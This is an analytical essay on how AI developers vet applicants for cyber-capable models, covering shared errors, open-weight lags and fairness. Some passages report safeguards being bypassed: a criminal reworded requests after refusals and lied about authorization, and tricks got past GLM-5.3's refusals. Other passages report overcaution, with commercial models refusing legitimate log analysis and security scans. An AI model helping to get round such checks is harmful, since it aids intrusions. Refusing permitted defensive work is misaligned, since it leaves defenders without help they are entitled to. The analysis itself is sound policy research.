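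Wrongful refusals and false acceptances may overlap across developers to different degrees. A researcher without an institution lacks the same paperwork wherever she applies, while a liar can change the story for each developer. If refusals overlapped completely and false acceptances were independent, separate vetting would do badly at both stopping malicious applicants and admitting honest ones. Malicious applicants would succeed 16.2% of the time, and 20% of honest applicants would be refused by every developer.

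Repeated applications to one developer raise a similar problem. Anthropic lets a refused applicant try again after seven days. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 18.3%, higher than for one application to each of the three developers. The attempts aren't independent, though, because a reviewer can compare the new application with the old one. But a determined liar may learn from each refusal what to fix, and the same changes may work at the next company.

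### What an approval is worth

In April 2026, some approvals were clearly more dangerous than others, but the formula counts them all equally. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organizations, while OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which was less capable at finding flaws, to thousands of vetted defenders. An attacker who got OpenAI's easier approval would have gained a useful tool, but a weaker one than Mythos Preview.

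OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) sets out a policy that models trained to be more permissive in security work need more restrictive deployment. To the extent that developers follow this principle, the least strict one lowers protection only for the capabilities its own models have. Anthropic's caution about Mythos remained useful as long as no laxer developer had a comparable model.

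A developer can also make up for a bad approval by monitoring what the user does. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, combines authentication of trusted users with monitoring, partly to catch thieves using stolen credentials. If monitoring stops a share m of malicious users before they do harm, the effective approval rate for malicious applicants falls from q to q(1 − m). A developer that approves 10% of malicious applicants but stops four in five of them in time therefore has the same effective rate as one that approves 2% and doesn't monitor them. If all three developers in the example stopped half, the total would fall from 16.2% to 8.3%. They wouldn't have to refuse any more honest applicants, although monitoring produces false alarms of its own.

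Monitoring depends on what the developer can see. In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit its permissive models where customers wanted zero data retention, which means OpenAI keeps no record of their requests. It had the same concern about third-party platforms, where it may know less about the user and the purpose. Anthropic allows zero retention for internal work by organizations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. These organizations may well deserve the trust, but without a record of their requests, Anthropic has to rely more on its initial vetting.

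Revoking access helps only if there is still harm to prevent. A developer has many chances to notice an intrusion that lasts months, but a ban can't take back an exploit the user already has. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects. The researcher should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the problem. Lenient approval is defensible on the same grounds if monitoring works as a later stage of checking, but that is a poor assumption when a single answer could be disastrous.

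The newest models add a more limited safeguard. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should keep an honest tester's agent out of other people's networks, but it protects less against a malicious user, who can lie about what they are authorized to test.

In other ways the formula is too optimistic. The Next Web reports that a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They hadn't passed anyone's vetting, so even a q of zero wouldn't have kept them out. Malicious users can also divide work among models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that a combination of models can produce harmful results more often than any one of them alone. A developer's vetting may therefore matter even if its model refuses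 every plainly harmful request.

### Weakest links and the unilateralist's curse

The economics paper *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes public goods by how individual contributions combine. For some goods, only the total counts. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount everyone gets equals the smallest contribution. A city wall protects its residents in this way, because an enemy will cross it at its lowest point.

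Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied this to computer security. In his model, two agents choose levels of effort x1 and x2. The system works with probability P(min(x1, x2)), which rises with the lower of the two efforts. Agent i values a working system at v and pays c for each unit of effort, and so maximizes

v_i · P(min(x1, x2)) − c_i · x_i

Effort above the other agent's level costs money and achieves nothing, so each agent matches the other, up to the level it would choose if it alone determined the outcome. The agent with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost therefore sets the result. For an AI developer, the cost of strict vetting includes revenue from lost customers, so the company that cares most about that loss relative to the harm vetting prevents would set the limit.

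Hirshleifer showed that groups underprovide weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, because nobody can rely on others to make up for their own neglect. Varian found that when agents are identical, self-interested effort is socially optimal regardless of how many there are. But if their costs vary, the agent with the highest cost determines the level of protection, and a larger group is more likely to include a reluctant agent. Adding a developer with little interest in vetting could therefore do more damage than adding one that resembles the existing developers.

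Agents in Varian's model also do better when they move in turn and can see earlier choices. They then settle on the highest effort that the less motivated agent will accept, whereas many worse outcomes would otherwise be stable too. Developers can see some of a rival's choices in its published vetting rules, but they can't see how carefully its reviewers apply them. Varian also showed that a legal standard of due care, with liability for anyone who falls short, can make the best outcome stable.

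Laboratory evidence broadly supports the theory. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer) confirmed its prediction that people free ride least under the weakest-link rule. But *One bad apple spoils the barrel* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) found that weakest-link groups suffer particularly when nobody knows how much is enough, because others can't compensate for one low contribution. That describes vetting fairly well, although experimental subjects are very different from companies. The model in *On the voluntary provision of "weakest‐link" public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) shows that lowering even one contributor's costs benefits everyone, so strict developers might gain from making verification cheaper for a lax one.

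The weakest-link rule strictly applies only when errors are shared. When errors are unrelated, vetting is more like what economists call a weaker-link good, for which low contributions matter most but higher ones still count. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that groups can sustain cooperation on such goods through self-enforcing arrangements that leave members better off.

The unilateralist's curse has a different cause, which is that one agent mistakes a harmful action for a beneficial one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one overestimates the benefits and goes ahead, which affects everyone. If an action is harmful and each of N agents has a probability p of wrongly thinking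 it beneficial, the chance that someone acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The same formula applies to the malicious applicant when every developer has the same error rate. When the harm equals one standard deviation of the agents' errors, the chance that at least one of four agents acts is about 50%.

All the agents in this model want what is best for everyone, so removing greed wouldn't solve the problem, though greed makes it worse. Three conscientious developers would still admit more malicious applicants between them than any one would alone. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents are less ready to act on their own judgment. They can pool their information, defer to a group decision, or demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, the estimated benefit that justifies acting rises from zero for a single agent to 0.54 standard deviations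 for two agents and 1 for four. A developer could apply the principle without talking to its rivals, by taking into account that a doubtful applicant may have come to it because the others rejected them.

The curse assumes that an action has the same effect whoever takes it and that everyone is acting for the common good. Neither assumption holds very well here, since developers offer different capabilities and earn money from approvals. Researchers also disagree about whether conformity is desirable. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much historical progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and says that an undiscriminating principle of conformity slows progress, but accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated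 fields and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three.

Weakest-link theory is the better guide to how much effort developers put into vetting, because it includes what they give up by being strict. The unilateralist's curse better fits their judgments about policy. For example, if every developer has to decide whether independent researchers as a group should get help with exploit development, they are all judging roughly the same question, and one mistaken yes is enough to release the capability.

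### Competition for customers

Competition could push the least strict developer to either loosen or tighten its vetting. The developer has a reason to loosen because approved customers bring in money, while most of the harm from a malicious customer falls on that customer's victims. But a serious attack using the developer's model could drive away customers and prompt government intervention. Both loosening and tightening occurred in 2026.

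OpenAI widened access to its cyber tools a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quoted an OpenAI researcher as saying that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. The Next Web saw the contrast as a commercial and political calculation, since OpenAI now had a model of access that the Trump administration could prefer to Anthropic's. Yet OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.4-Cyber itself to vetted vendors, organizations and researchers. AppSec Santa (2026), a security site, reported that OpenAI tightened its rules on April 30 by restricting the model to verified defenders, but this is weak evidence of a change of course because OpenAI had announced much the same limit two weeks earlier.

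The strictest limits of the summer came from the US government. In late April, the White House had already opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos to 120 organizations, citing misuse and a shortage of computing power. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, and called this a temporary step. The government had lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models by July 1, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Later that month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) still described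 the administration as dictating which companies could use new models. These months are therefore weak evidence of what the developers would have done under competition alone.

From August, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted more kinds of customers while requiring more security from them. OpenAI let firms such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build its security models into products and services, Axios reported, at about the time it began to require physical security keys. In October, Anthropic opened the Mythos models to vetted teams outside Glasswing, as announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and set its December deadline for phishing-resistant login. Anthropic had evidence that wider access helps defenders. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between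 April and July.

A developer can widen eligibility without raising q if it examines each applicant just as carefully, but more malicious users will get through at any given q. The most visible competition has been over price. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page now advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, up from $10 million in February. Anthropic's delays in deciding Red Team applications suggest that it isn't approving customers with little scrutiny. On this evidence, competition has widened access, but there is no clear sign that it has made the checks more lenient. Outsiders would find it hard to tell if developers had quietly loosened them.

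### The case for keeping the rules different

Separate rules let developers learn from one another. If one company accepts a client reference as evidence and another requires accreditation, comparing their results could show which rule stops more malicious applicants for each honest one it refuses. A common rule would prevent this comparison. For now, developers get only part of this benefit because they can read each other's rules but can't see each other's error rates.

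Differences in standards also keep one company's error from applying to all of them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes research on what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. A shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each of them and still leave society worse off, because their failures coincide. The paper also covers research that measures how systems with shared components repeatedly exclude the same people. In matching markets, however, a shared rule can help applicants find a viable match, though it makes outcomes more variable for high-risk individuals.

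*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against condemning a single rule by quick analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a uniform crop. It gives more weight to the objection that a single rule uses information less well than several different rules. The majority vote in the illustrative table shows how large that loss could be. If errors are unrelated, the vote admits 0.8% of malicious applicants and excludes 21.2% of legitimate ones. Both rates are lower than under the common decision, because three imperfect judgments contain more information than one fairly good one.

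When developers vet applicants separately, the most favorable judgment determines whether an applicant gets access, and the other developers' refusals have no effect. To get the benefit of a majority vote, developers would have to tell one another whom they had refused.

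## What vetting achieves when open-weight models need none

Even if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google pooled their judgments and never again approved a malicious applicant, attackers could still download an open-weight model and run it without anyone's approval. Vetting can't keep a capability from attackers once an open-weight model has it, so the main benefit of vetting is to delay their access. In hacking, the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones, whose weights stay private, by roughly four to seven months.

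### Why nobody can vet a download

Claude and ChatGPT run on servers that their developers own or rent, so the developers can check who sent each request, filter the answer, keep a record and close the account. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets a copy of its weights, the numbers that training produced, and can run it on their own hardware, where the developer has no log to read or account to close. The developer also can't recall the copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes these controls as "lost permanently" after release.

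A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it. But the refusals depend on the model's weights, which anyone with a copy can change. According to AISI, this kind of training is often easy to reverse.

Many users won't need to remove a model's safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but refused none of ten tasks that simply asked it to develop an exploit. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic tested the next version in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). Simple tricks got past its refusals 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude with its safeguards on.

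In August, Z.ai initially limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This was effectively a trusted access program, but the vetting ended when Z.ai published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require.

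### How far open models trail in hacking

AISI measures the lag by finding the closed model that an open one matches and comparing their release dates. For its July analysis, AISI gave the models 70 short tasks testing skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that test as Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

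AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It trusts the shorter figure more because it has more short tasks than simulated networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

The newest result, from December 8, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three new networks with stronger security measures. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, about five months after the restricted model it matched. AISI concluded that the lag had stayed broadly the same while openly available models had become more capable. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Closed models had already advanced further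 by then. A week earlier, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's two Astra models had beaten the hardest network AISI had built.

Epoch AI, a research group, finds a slightly longer lag using its index of hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so those models date from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues instead treat GLM-5.3 as comparable to Mythos Preview, which would make the lag only about four months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing an open rival as both powerful and unguarded. The two findings may still be compatible, because a model can build some complete exploits and score lower across a whole index. The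 Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate between the two, 5.7 months, which Lyptus Research based on 291 tasks.

A general capability lag would be a poor substitute for any of these numbers, because it can be shorter or longer than the hacking lag. Epoch AI puts the general lag at an average of four months since January 2026, which is shorter than its hacking lag. CAISI found that the general lag was longer for GLM-5.2, whose overall abilities matched those of a model from December 2025 and whose hacking abilities matched those of one from February 2026.

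The lag also varies by hacking task. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. GLM-5.2 did much worse at writing exploits. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how powerful an exploit the model builds from each. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, Opus 4.8 at 38.1% and Mythos Preview at 57.2%.

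Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, had the same weakness in July. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI (2026), it never managed to run any code an attacker might choose, the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

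This pattern somewhat favors defenders. An analyst reading the logs of a break-in loses little by using an open model, while an attacker who needs a new exploit for a well-protected browser loses more. But attackers also have to find flaws, and the fact that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 suggests that open models' weakness at building attacks doesn't last.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's poor exploit results may be due to distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If so, a developer that stops unvetted users from getting exploits out of its model would also limit how well models distilled from it can write them. Vetting would then help prolong the lag between open-weight and frontier models, which it depends on to be effective.

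### Biology

The biology evidence is much thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. CAISI found that it answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models. However, CAISI scored willingness and detail but not accuracy, so a wrong answer would have scored as well as an equally detailed correct one.

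"A few months" is too vague for a calculation, and it describes how far open models trail general models rather than a specialized one such as GPT-Rosalind. The lag in hacking can't be used instead, because AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. An open model that equals a restricted one on written biology questions might also change less in practice than its scores suggest. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with unfiltered models did no better at completing the core laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet.

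### Vetting as a head start

The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose an open equivalent arrives L weeks after the launch of a restricted model. A defender waits w weeks for approval and then takes p weeks to find and repair the flaws in its systems. It finishes ahead of the attackers by

L − w − p weeks

If open-weight models lag by 26 weeks, approval takes two weeks and repairs take 12, the defender has a head start of 12 weeks. If the lag is only 12 weeks, attackers get an equivalent model two weeks before the defender finishes its repairs.

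All the measured lags are longer than 12 weeks, some only slightly. The table keeps w at 2, Anthropic's target for Red Team applications, and p at 12, which is an assumption.

| Measurement of the hacking lag | Lag in weeks | Head start in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | 26–43 | 12–29 |
| AISI, July 2026 | 17–30 | 3–16 |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | 25 | 11 |
| Barry, October 2026 | 26–30 | 12–16 |
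| AISI, December 2026 (Mythos 5 to Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights) | about 22 | about 8 |

A head start of 3 to 16 weeks is useful but easy to waste. A developer controls its vetting queue but not how far open-weight models lag, and each week it cuts from the queue adds a week to the head start.

Waiting to become eligible can take far longer than the paperwork. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and opened its Mythos models to vetted teams outside Project Glasswing in October, about 26 weeks later. Even if open-weight models took 30 weeks to catch up, the longest current lag, those teams had about four weeks for repairs before attackers could expect a match for Mythos Preview. The teams also got a stronger model, Mythos 5, but an open-weight model matched it in November.

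A defender whom every developer refuses has no head start, however long the lag. She gets the capability when the attackers do, so a false rejection leaves her and her clients exposed for the full 12 weeks of her repairs. Early access for other people can reduce this harm, because most organizations get repairs for their browsers and operating systems from the makers. This is a good argument for serving the makers of widely used software first, as Google does in what Flynn calls an "adaptation window". But their early access doesn't help protect software that the refused defender's client wrote in-house.

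Security fixes can help attackers. Mozilla publishes fixes to the Firefox browser's code before it ships them to users, and each fix points to the flaw it closes. Ament, Edelman and Barry (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026) gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The model built a web page that took a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 in computing each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

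The Firefox project cost more than $100,000, and the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about the same spending. Even so, the Firefox result weakens the simple formula, which assumes that attackers need a model as good as the one that found the flaw. A published fix lets them use a weaker model, which they may already have. The dangerous part of p is therefore the time between publication and installation, when the lag offers little protection. Faster updates shorten that time, and both browsers now ship them weekly.

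Preparing for a new pathogen requires vaccines, stockpiles and better detection, which can take years and can't be delivered as a weekly update, so L − w − p would be negative at any plausible lag. A delay may still be worthwhile because fewer people have the capability in the meantime, but the argument that defenders use the time to finish their repairs doesn't apply.

### Who moves to open models

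The best-documented cases involve honest users. While OpenAI was testing one of its systems, an autonomous agent accidentally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and got into some of its data and credentials. Hugging Face asked a commercially hosted model to analyze the logs. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* reports that the model refused on safety grounds, so the company used GLM-5.2. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a similar experience with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in which Fable's safeguards flagged a request for a security scan of the program OpenWorker.

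TechCrunch reported in 2026 on security researchers who met inconsistent refusals and turned to Chinese open models such as GLM. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, which relays that article, describes the vetted programs and guardrails as hindering network defenders and the researchers who study attacks. Soni and Singh reported for Reuters that the fallout was giving Chinese open models another boost in Silicon Valley.

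Refusals clearly push some honest users toward open-weight models, but these accounts are weak evidence of how many of the users who switch are honest, because criminals won't publish blog posts about switching as a company may. Some of the honest users might have chosen an open model anyway, to keep sensitive logs on their own machines.

The limited evidence about criminals is mixed. Researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported in August. But a young man in Addis Ababa broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes the case, based on a report by OALABS Research, which had obtained his working files. He told the models he was doing authorized testing. In more than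 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on.

Uren thinks this man could now do the same with a model on his own computer. That may be true, but he used what was convenient, and a developer that vetted him would probably not have taken his word that he had permission. The most important unknown here is probably how many people like him would then set up an open model and how many would give up. Developers also can't monitor the people who switch. A developer can at least notice and ban a criminal among its own customers, though ten flags in 1,000 sessions don't inspire much confidence.

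### Whether restriction still reduces harm

Critics of restriction mostly base their case on marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. They argue that if attackers have an equally good tool, withholding a model protects nobody and hinders only the defenders who obey the rules.

Security leaders applied this reasoning in June, after the US government's directive led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, more than 40 people, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, signed a letter from a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. They wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Stamos said the White House seemed to have been alarmed by Fable's ability to write a proof of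 concept, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. The signatories argued that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos warned of a precedent that American models can't do defensive research.

The letter is good evidence of what experienced defenders think they lose. But the signatories were defending a public model that already had strict guardrails, so the letter isn't an argument against all vetting. Stamos himself distinguished Fable from the Mythos models, which only vetted organizations could use and which could turn a proof of concept into a complete autonomous attack.

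Uren goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He thinks governments should focus on securing systems instead. In June he accepted that open models could speed up an expert's work but couldn't run a whole attack by themselves. A month later, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which strengthens his case on this point.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, checks the marginal-risk argument against later events. He had argued that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview and that more than a month after its release there was little public sign of disaster. He thought even an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have sped up existing trends rather than changed the kind of risk. A run of critical flaw disclosures followed, which some people named "Black October". Lambert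 largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it and isn't a security expert.

He is right that finding an exploit is only one step, since the attacker in the Firefox experiment would still have to get victims to visit the malicious page. But a month or two without a public catastrophe is weak evidence, because victims can take a long time to discover a break-in and may not publicize it. Black October is hard to interpret too, because defenders searching harder would also produce a wave of disclosures.

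Supporters of restriction can point to the delay and to the computing power that large open models need. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on data-center chips in cloud servers, and Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes Kimi K3 as China's largest open-weight model to date. Many attackers will have to rent such machines or pay a company to run the model for them, and that company could check its customers. In practice the checks seem weak. Ament and colleagues triggered no safeguards at any provider, including Z.ai, although they had presented the work as a security exercise. Price isn't much of an obstacle either. AISI estimated that a long attack run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the Opus models it matched.

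If hosting companies did check their customers, they would delay attackers until a comparable model could run on hardware that people own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year. That finding concerns general ability, and the lag for hacking ability could differ, but it suggests that hosting checks could delay attackers who can't afford their own servers by several months.

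Open-weight models also still trail the strongest closed models. GLM-5.3 could break Firefox but not Chrome, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed model from June rather than the newest Astra models. Withholding the strongest models therefore protects the hardest targets, which tend to include the systems whose failure would do the most damage. It does little for a small company with an unpatched server, because open models can already break into one.

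Restricting a capability makes most sense when no open model has it, and the case for restriction weakens as open models catch up. A block that was sensible at launch can become mostly a burden on defenders about half a year later. It would still stop some people who can't or won't run their own model, perhaps including the man in Addis Ababa, but for routine hacking, better monitoring could deal with many of them with less burden on everyone else. Relaxing biology blocks on the same schedule would be rash before anyone has properly measured how far open models lag behind, because a single successful attack could do irreversible harm.

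### Open weights as a check on private gatekeepers

Open weights also limit the power of the companies that do the vetting. If they all refuse a researcher, rightly or wrongly, she can still use an open-weight model, and nobody can take it away from her later. In June a government directive was enough to cut users off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but a security team running GLM on its own servers could have kept working. AISI counts this dependability among the benefits of open weights, along with privacy and the freedom to adapt a model to a specific task.

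Soni and Singh reported that Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. His company's business depends on open models, but it had also recently needed one in an emergency. Lambert makes the related point that open models provide balance.

This check can't be selective, because the weights available to an unfairly refused consultant are equally available to applicants whom the developers were right to refuse. They are also less useful to her than to a bank with its own engineers, since smaller open models, Flynn notes, may struggle with complex repairs and leave a team to build its own tools. Publication is also voluntary. Z.ai decided in August who should have GLM-5.3 first, and if it had kept that program in place, the consultant would have faced another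 developer that could refuse her.

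## When unequal access is unfair

A refusal costs a security consultant a useful tool, but it isn't unfair just because it hurts her. People who call vetting unfair have at least four different complaints:

- Developers treat similar applicants differently.
- Their criteria track an applicant's size, wealth or nationality instead of the risk of misuse.
- They give no reasons for a refusal and offer no review.
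- Approved firms gain a market advantage over refused rivals.

Inconsistent standards cause only part of the complaint about similar applicants. The other three complaints would remain even if every developer used the same rules, and some would probably get worse.

### Similar applicants, different answers

The best-documented case comes from a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. A security researcher at a large company wrote that Anthropic had verified them instantly. They then applied to OpenAI as an individual, for personal research. They passed the identity check, but OpenAI's site showed a message that it couldn't verify their identity or that the account was ineligible. Support wouldn't explain the result and said the program allowed neither retries nor appeals at the time. A coworker on the same team got OpenAI's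 approval after trying a few different devices.

Anthropic accepted a researcher whom OpenAI turned away, and OpenAI accepted one member of a team but not another. The difference within OpenAI is harder to defend than the one between companies, if the teammates really were alike. But the researcher suspected a software bug, perhaps triggered by an earlier application they had mistakenly sent through the organization route. The cause isn't clear from the thread, which gives only one person's account and ends with OpenAI moving the discussion to a private support ticket. OpenAI has apologized for a similar error, a fault in its verification process that led it to remove some individuals' Daybreak Blue access and ask them to apply again.

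Philosophers use the term formal justice for the duty to treat like cases alike. It requires a decision-maker to apply a rule consistently, whatever the rule is. But whether two people are alike depends on the purpose of the comparison. Two researchers may be equally unlikely to misuse an exploit, while one protects a hospital network and the other studies old video games. A developer that vets only for trustworthiness should treat them the same, but one that rations a scarce tool by public benefit need not.

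If the teammates were alike, the refused one has a straightforward claim against OpenAI, because the same company gave two answers under the same rule. It is much less clear that anyone has such a claim when two companies give different answers. A bank doesn't wrong a borrower just because another bank would have lent her the money. Anthropic and OpenAI each have their own models, information and tolerance for risk, and neither has promised to follow the other's judgment. If they disagree about an applicant, one of them may well have made a mistake without necessarily treating the applicant unjustly.

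The duty would apply across companies if a single body decided for all of them. The US government already takes part in Anthropic's reviews for Specialized Access, and in June it approved the customers who could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If it accepted an applicant for one company's model and rejected her for another company's equally capable model, she could fairly ask it to explain the difference.

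A developer can also create obligations by publishing its criteria. Someone who pays for a penetration-testing certificate because Anthropic lists it has some claim to have Anthropic consider it. Her claim is weaker than if Anthropic had promised her approval, which it doesn't guarantee.

### Exclusion across a whole domain

Independent companies may not owe applicants consistency with one another, but their combined decisions can cause serious harm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes how employers or lenders could lock particular applicants out of the whole market if they all screen people with the same algorithm.

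The moral argument comes from the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who begin by arguing that a single arbitrary decision doesn't generally wrong anyone. Suppose an employer's software rejects a good candidate because of an accidental pattern in its training data. The employer has served its own interests badly, but it had no duty to the candidate to pursue those interests well. Racial discrimination and broken promises are still wrong, but for reasons other than arbitrariness.

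Creel and Hellman think this changes when many employers use the same software, or different software trained on the same data. The accidental pattern then excludes the candidate from much of the job market. Most moral theories count the loss of so many opportunities as a serious harm that needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even a rule that serves the employers' aims may not be justified if the harm is great. Creel and Hellman call software that judges people uniformly across a sector an "algorithmic leviathan". How bad it is depends on how much of the sector it controls and how important that sector is to people's lives.

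Their remedy addresses the uniformity more than the arbitrariness. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified, and two equally accurate programs each miss a different one. If every employer uses the same program, one good candidate never gets an interview. If employers choose between the programs at random for each decision, both of the missed candidates have a chance at an interview.

Applied to AI access, this argument supports having different standards across developers. Developers whose rules are odd in different ways will exclude different people, which is roughly the effect Creel and Hellman want from randomization. But deliberately randomizing vetting decisions would be a bad idea, because a malicious applicant could keep applying until they were approved.

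The argument is more troubling where the developers already agree. All three companies reserve their most permissive access for organizations, with a few exceptions at OpenAI, so an independent researcher who is refused by one usually can't get it from another, however good her record. Organizations can supervise their staff and usually have more to lose from misuse, so the rule isn't arbitrary, but it is a crude substitute for judging the researcher herself.

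### Measuring who fails everywhere

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure such exclusion. They define outcome homogenization as the extent to which the same people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. For three decision-makers with failure rates r1, r2 and r3, their measure for individuals is

H = (share of people who fail everywhere) ÷ (r1 · r2 · r3)

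If H is 1, people are refused everywhere no more often than they would be if errors were unrelated. With the illustrative refusal rates of 20%, 30% and 40% for honest applicants, unrelated errors would exclude 2.4% of them everywhere. If 12% were actually excluded everywhere, H would be 5.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared training data raises H. They trained simple models on several datasets, including 1,000 German credit contracts and census records covering 3.6 million Americans. The census models predicted whether someone had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The experiment compared models that all learned from the same records with models that each learned from different records drawn from the same source.

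Sharing records usually raised H, though not in every test. The models' error rates barely differed between the two versions, so a company that checked only its own model's accuracy would have missed the problem. The census models also failed the same individuals more than the same racial groups, so an audit of group averages could overlook someone whom every model gets wrong.

In further experiments, models built on a shared general-purpose model didn't consistently have a higher H. For images, the models trained from scratch had the highest H, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Shared components are therefore a reason to look for shared failures, but they don't prove that any exist.

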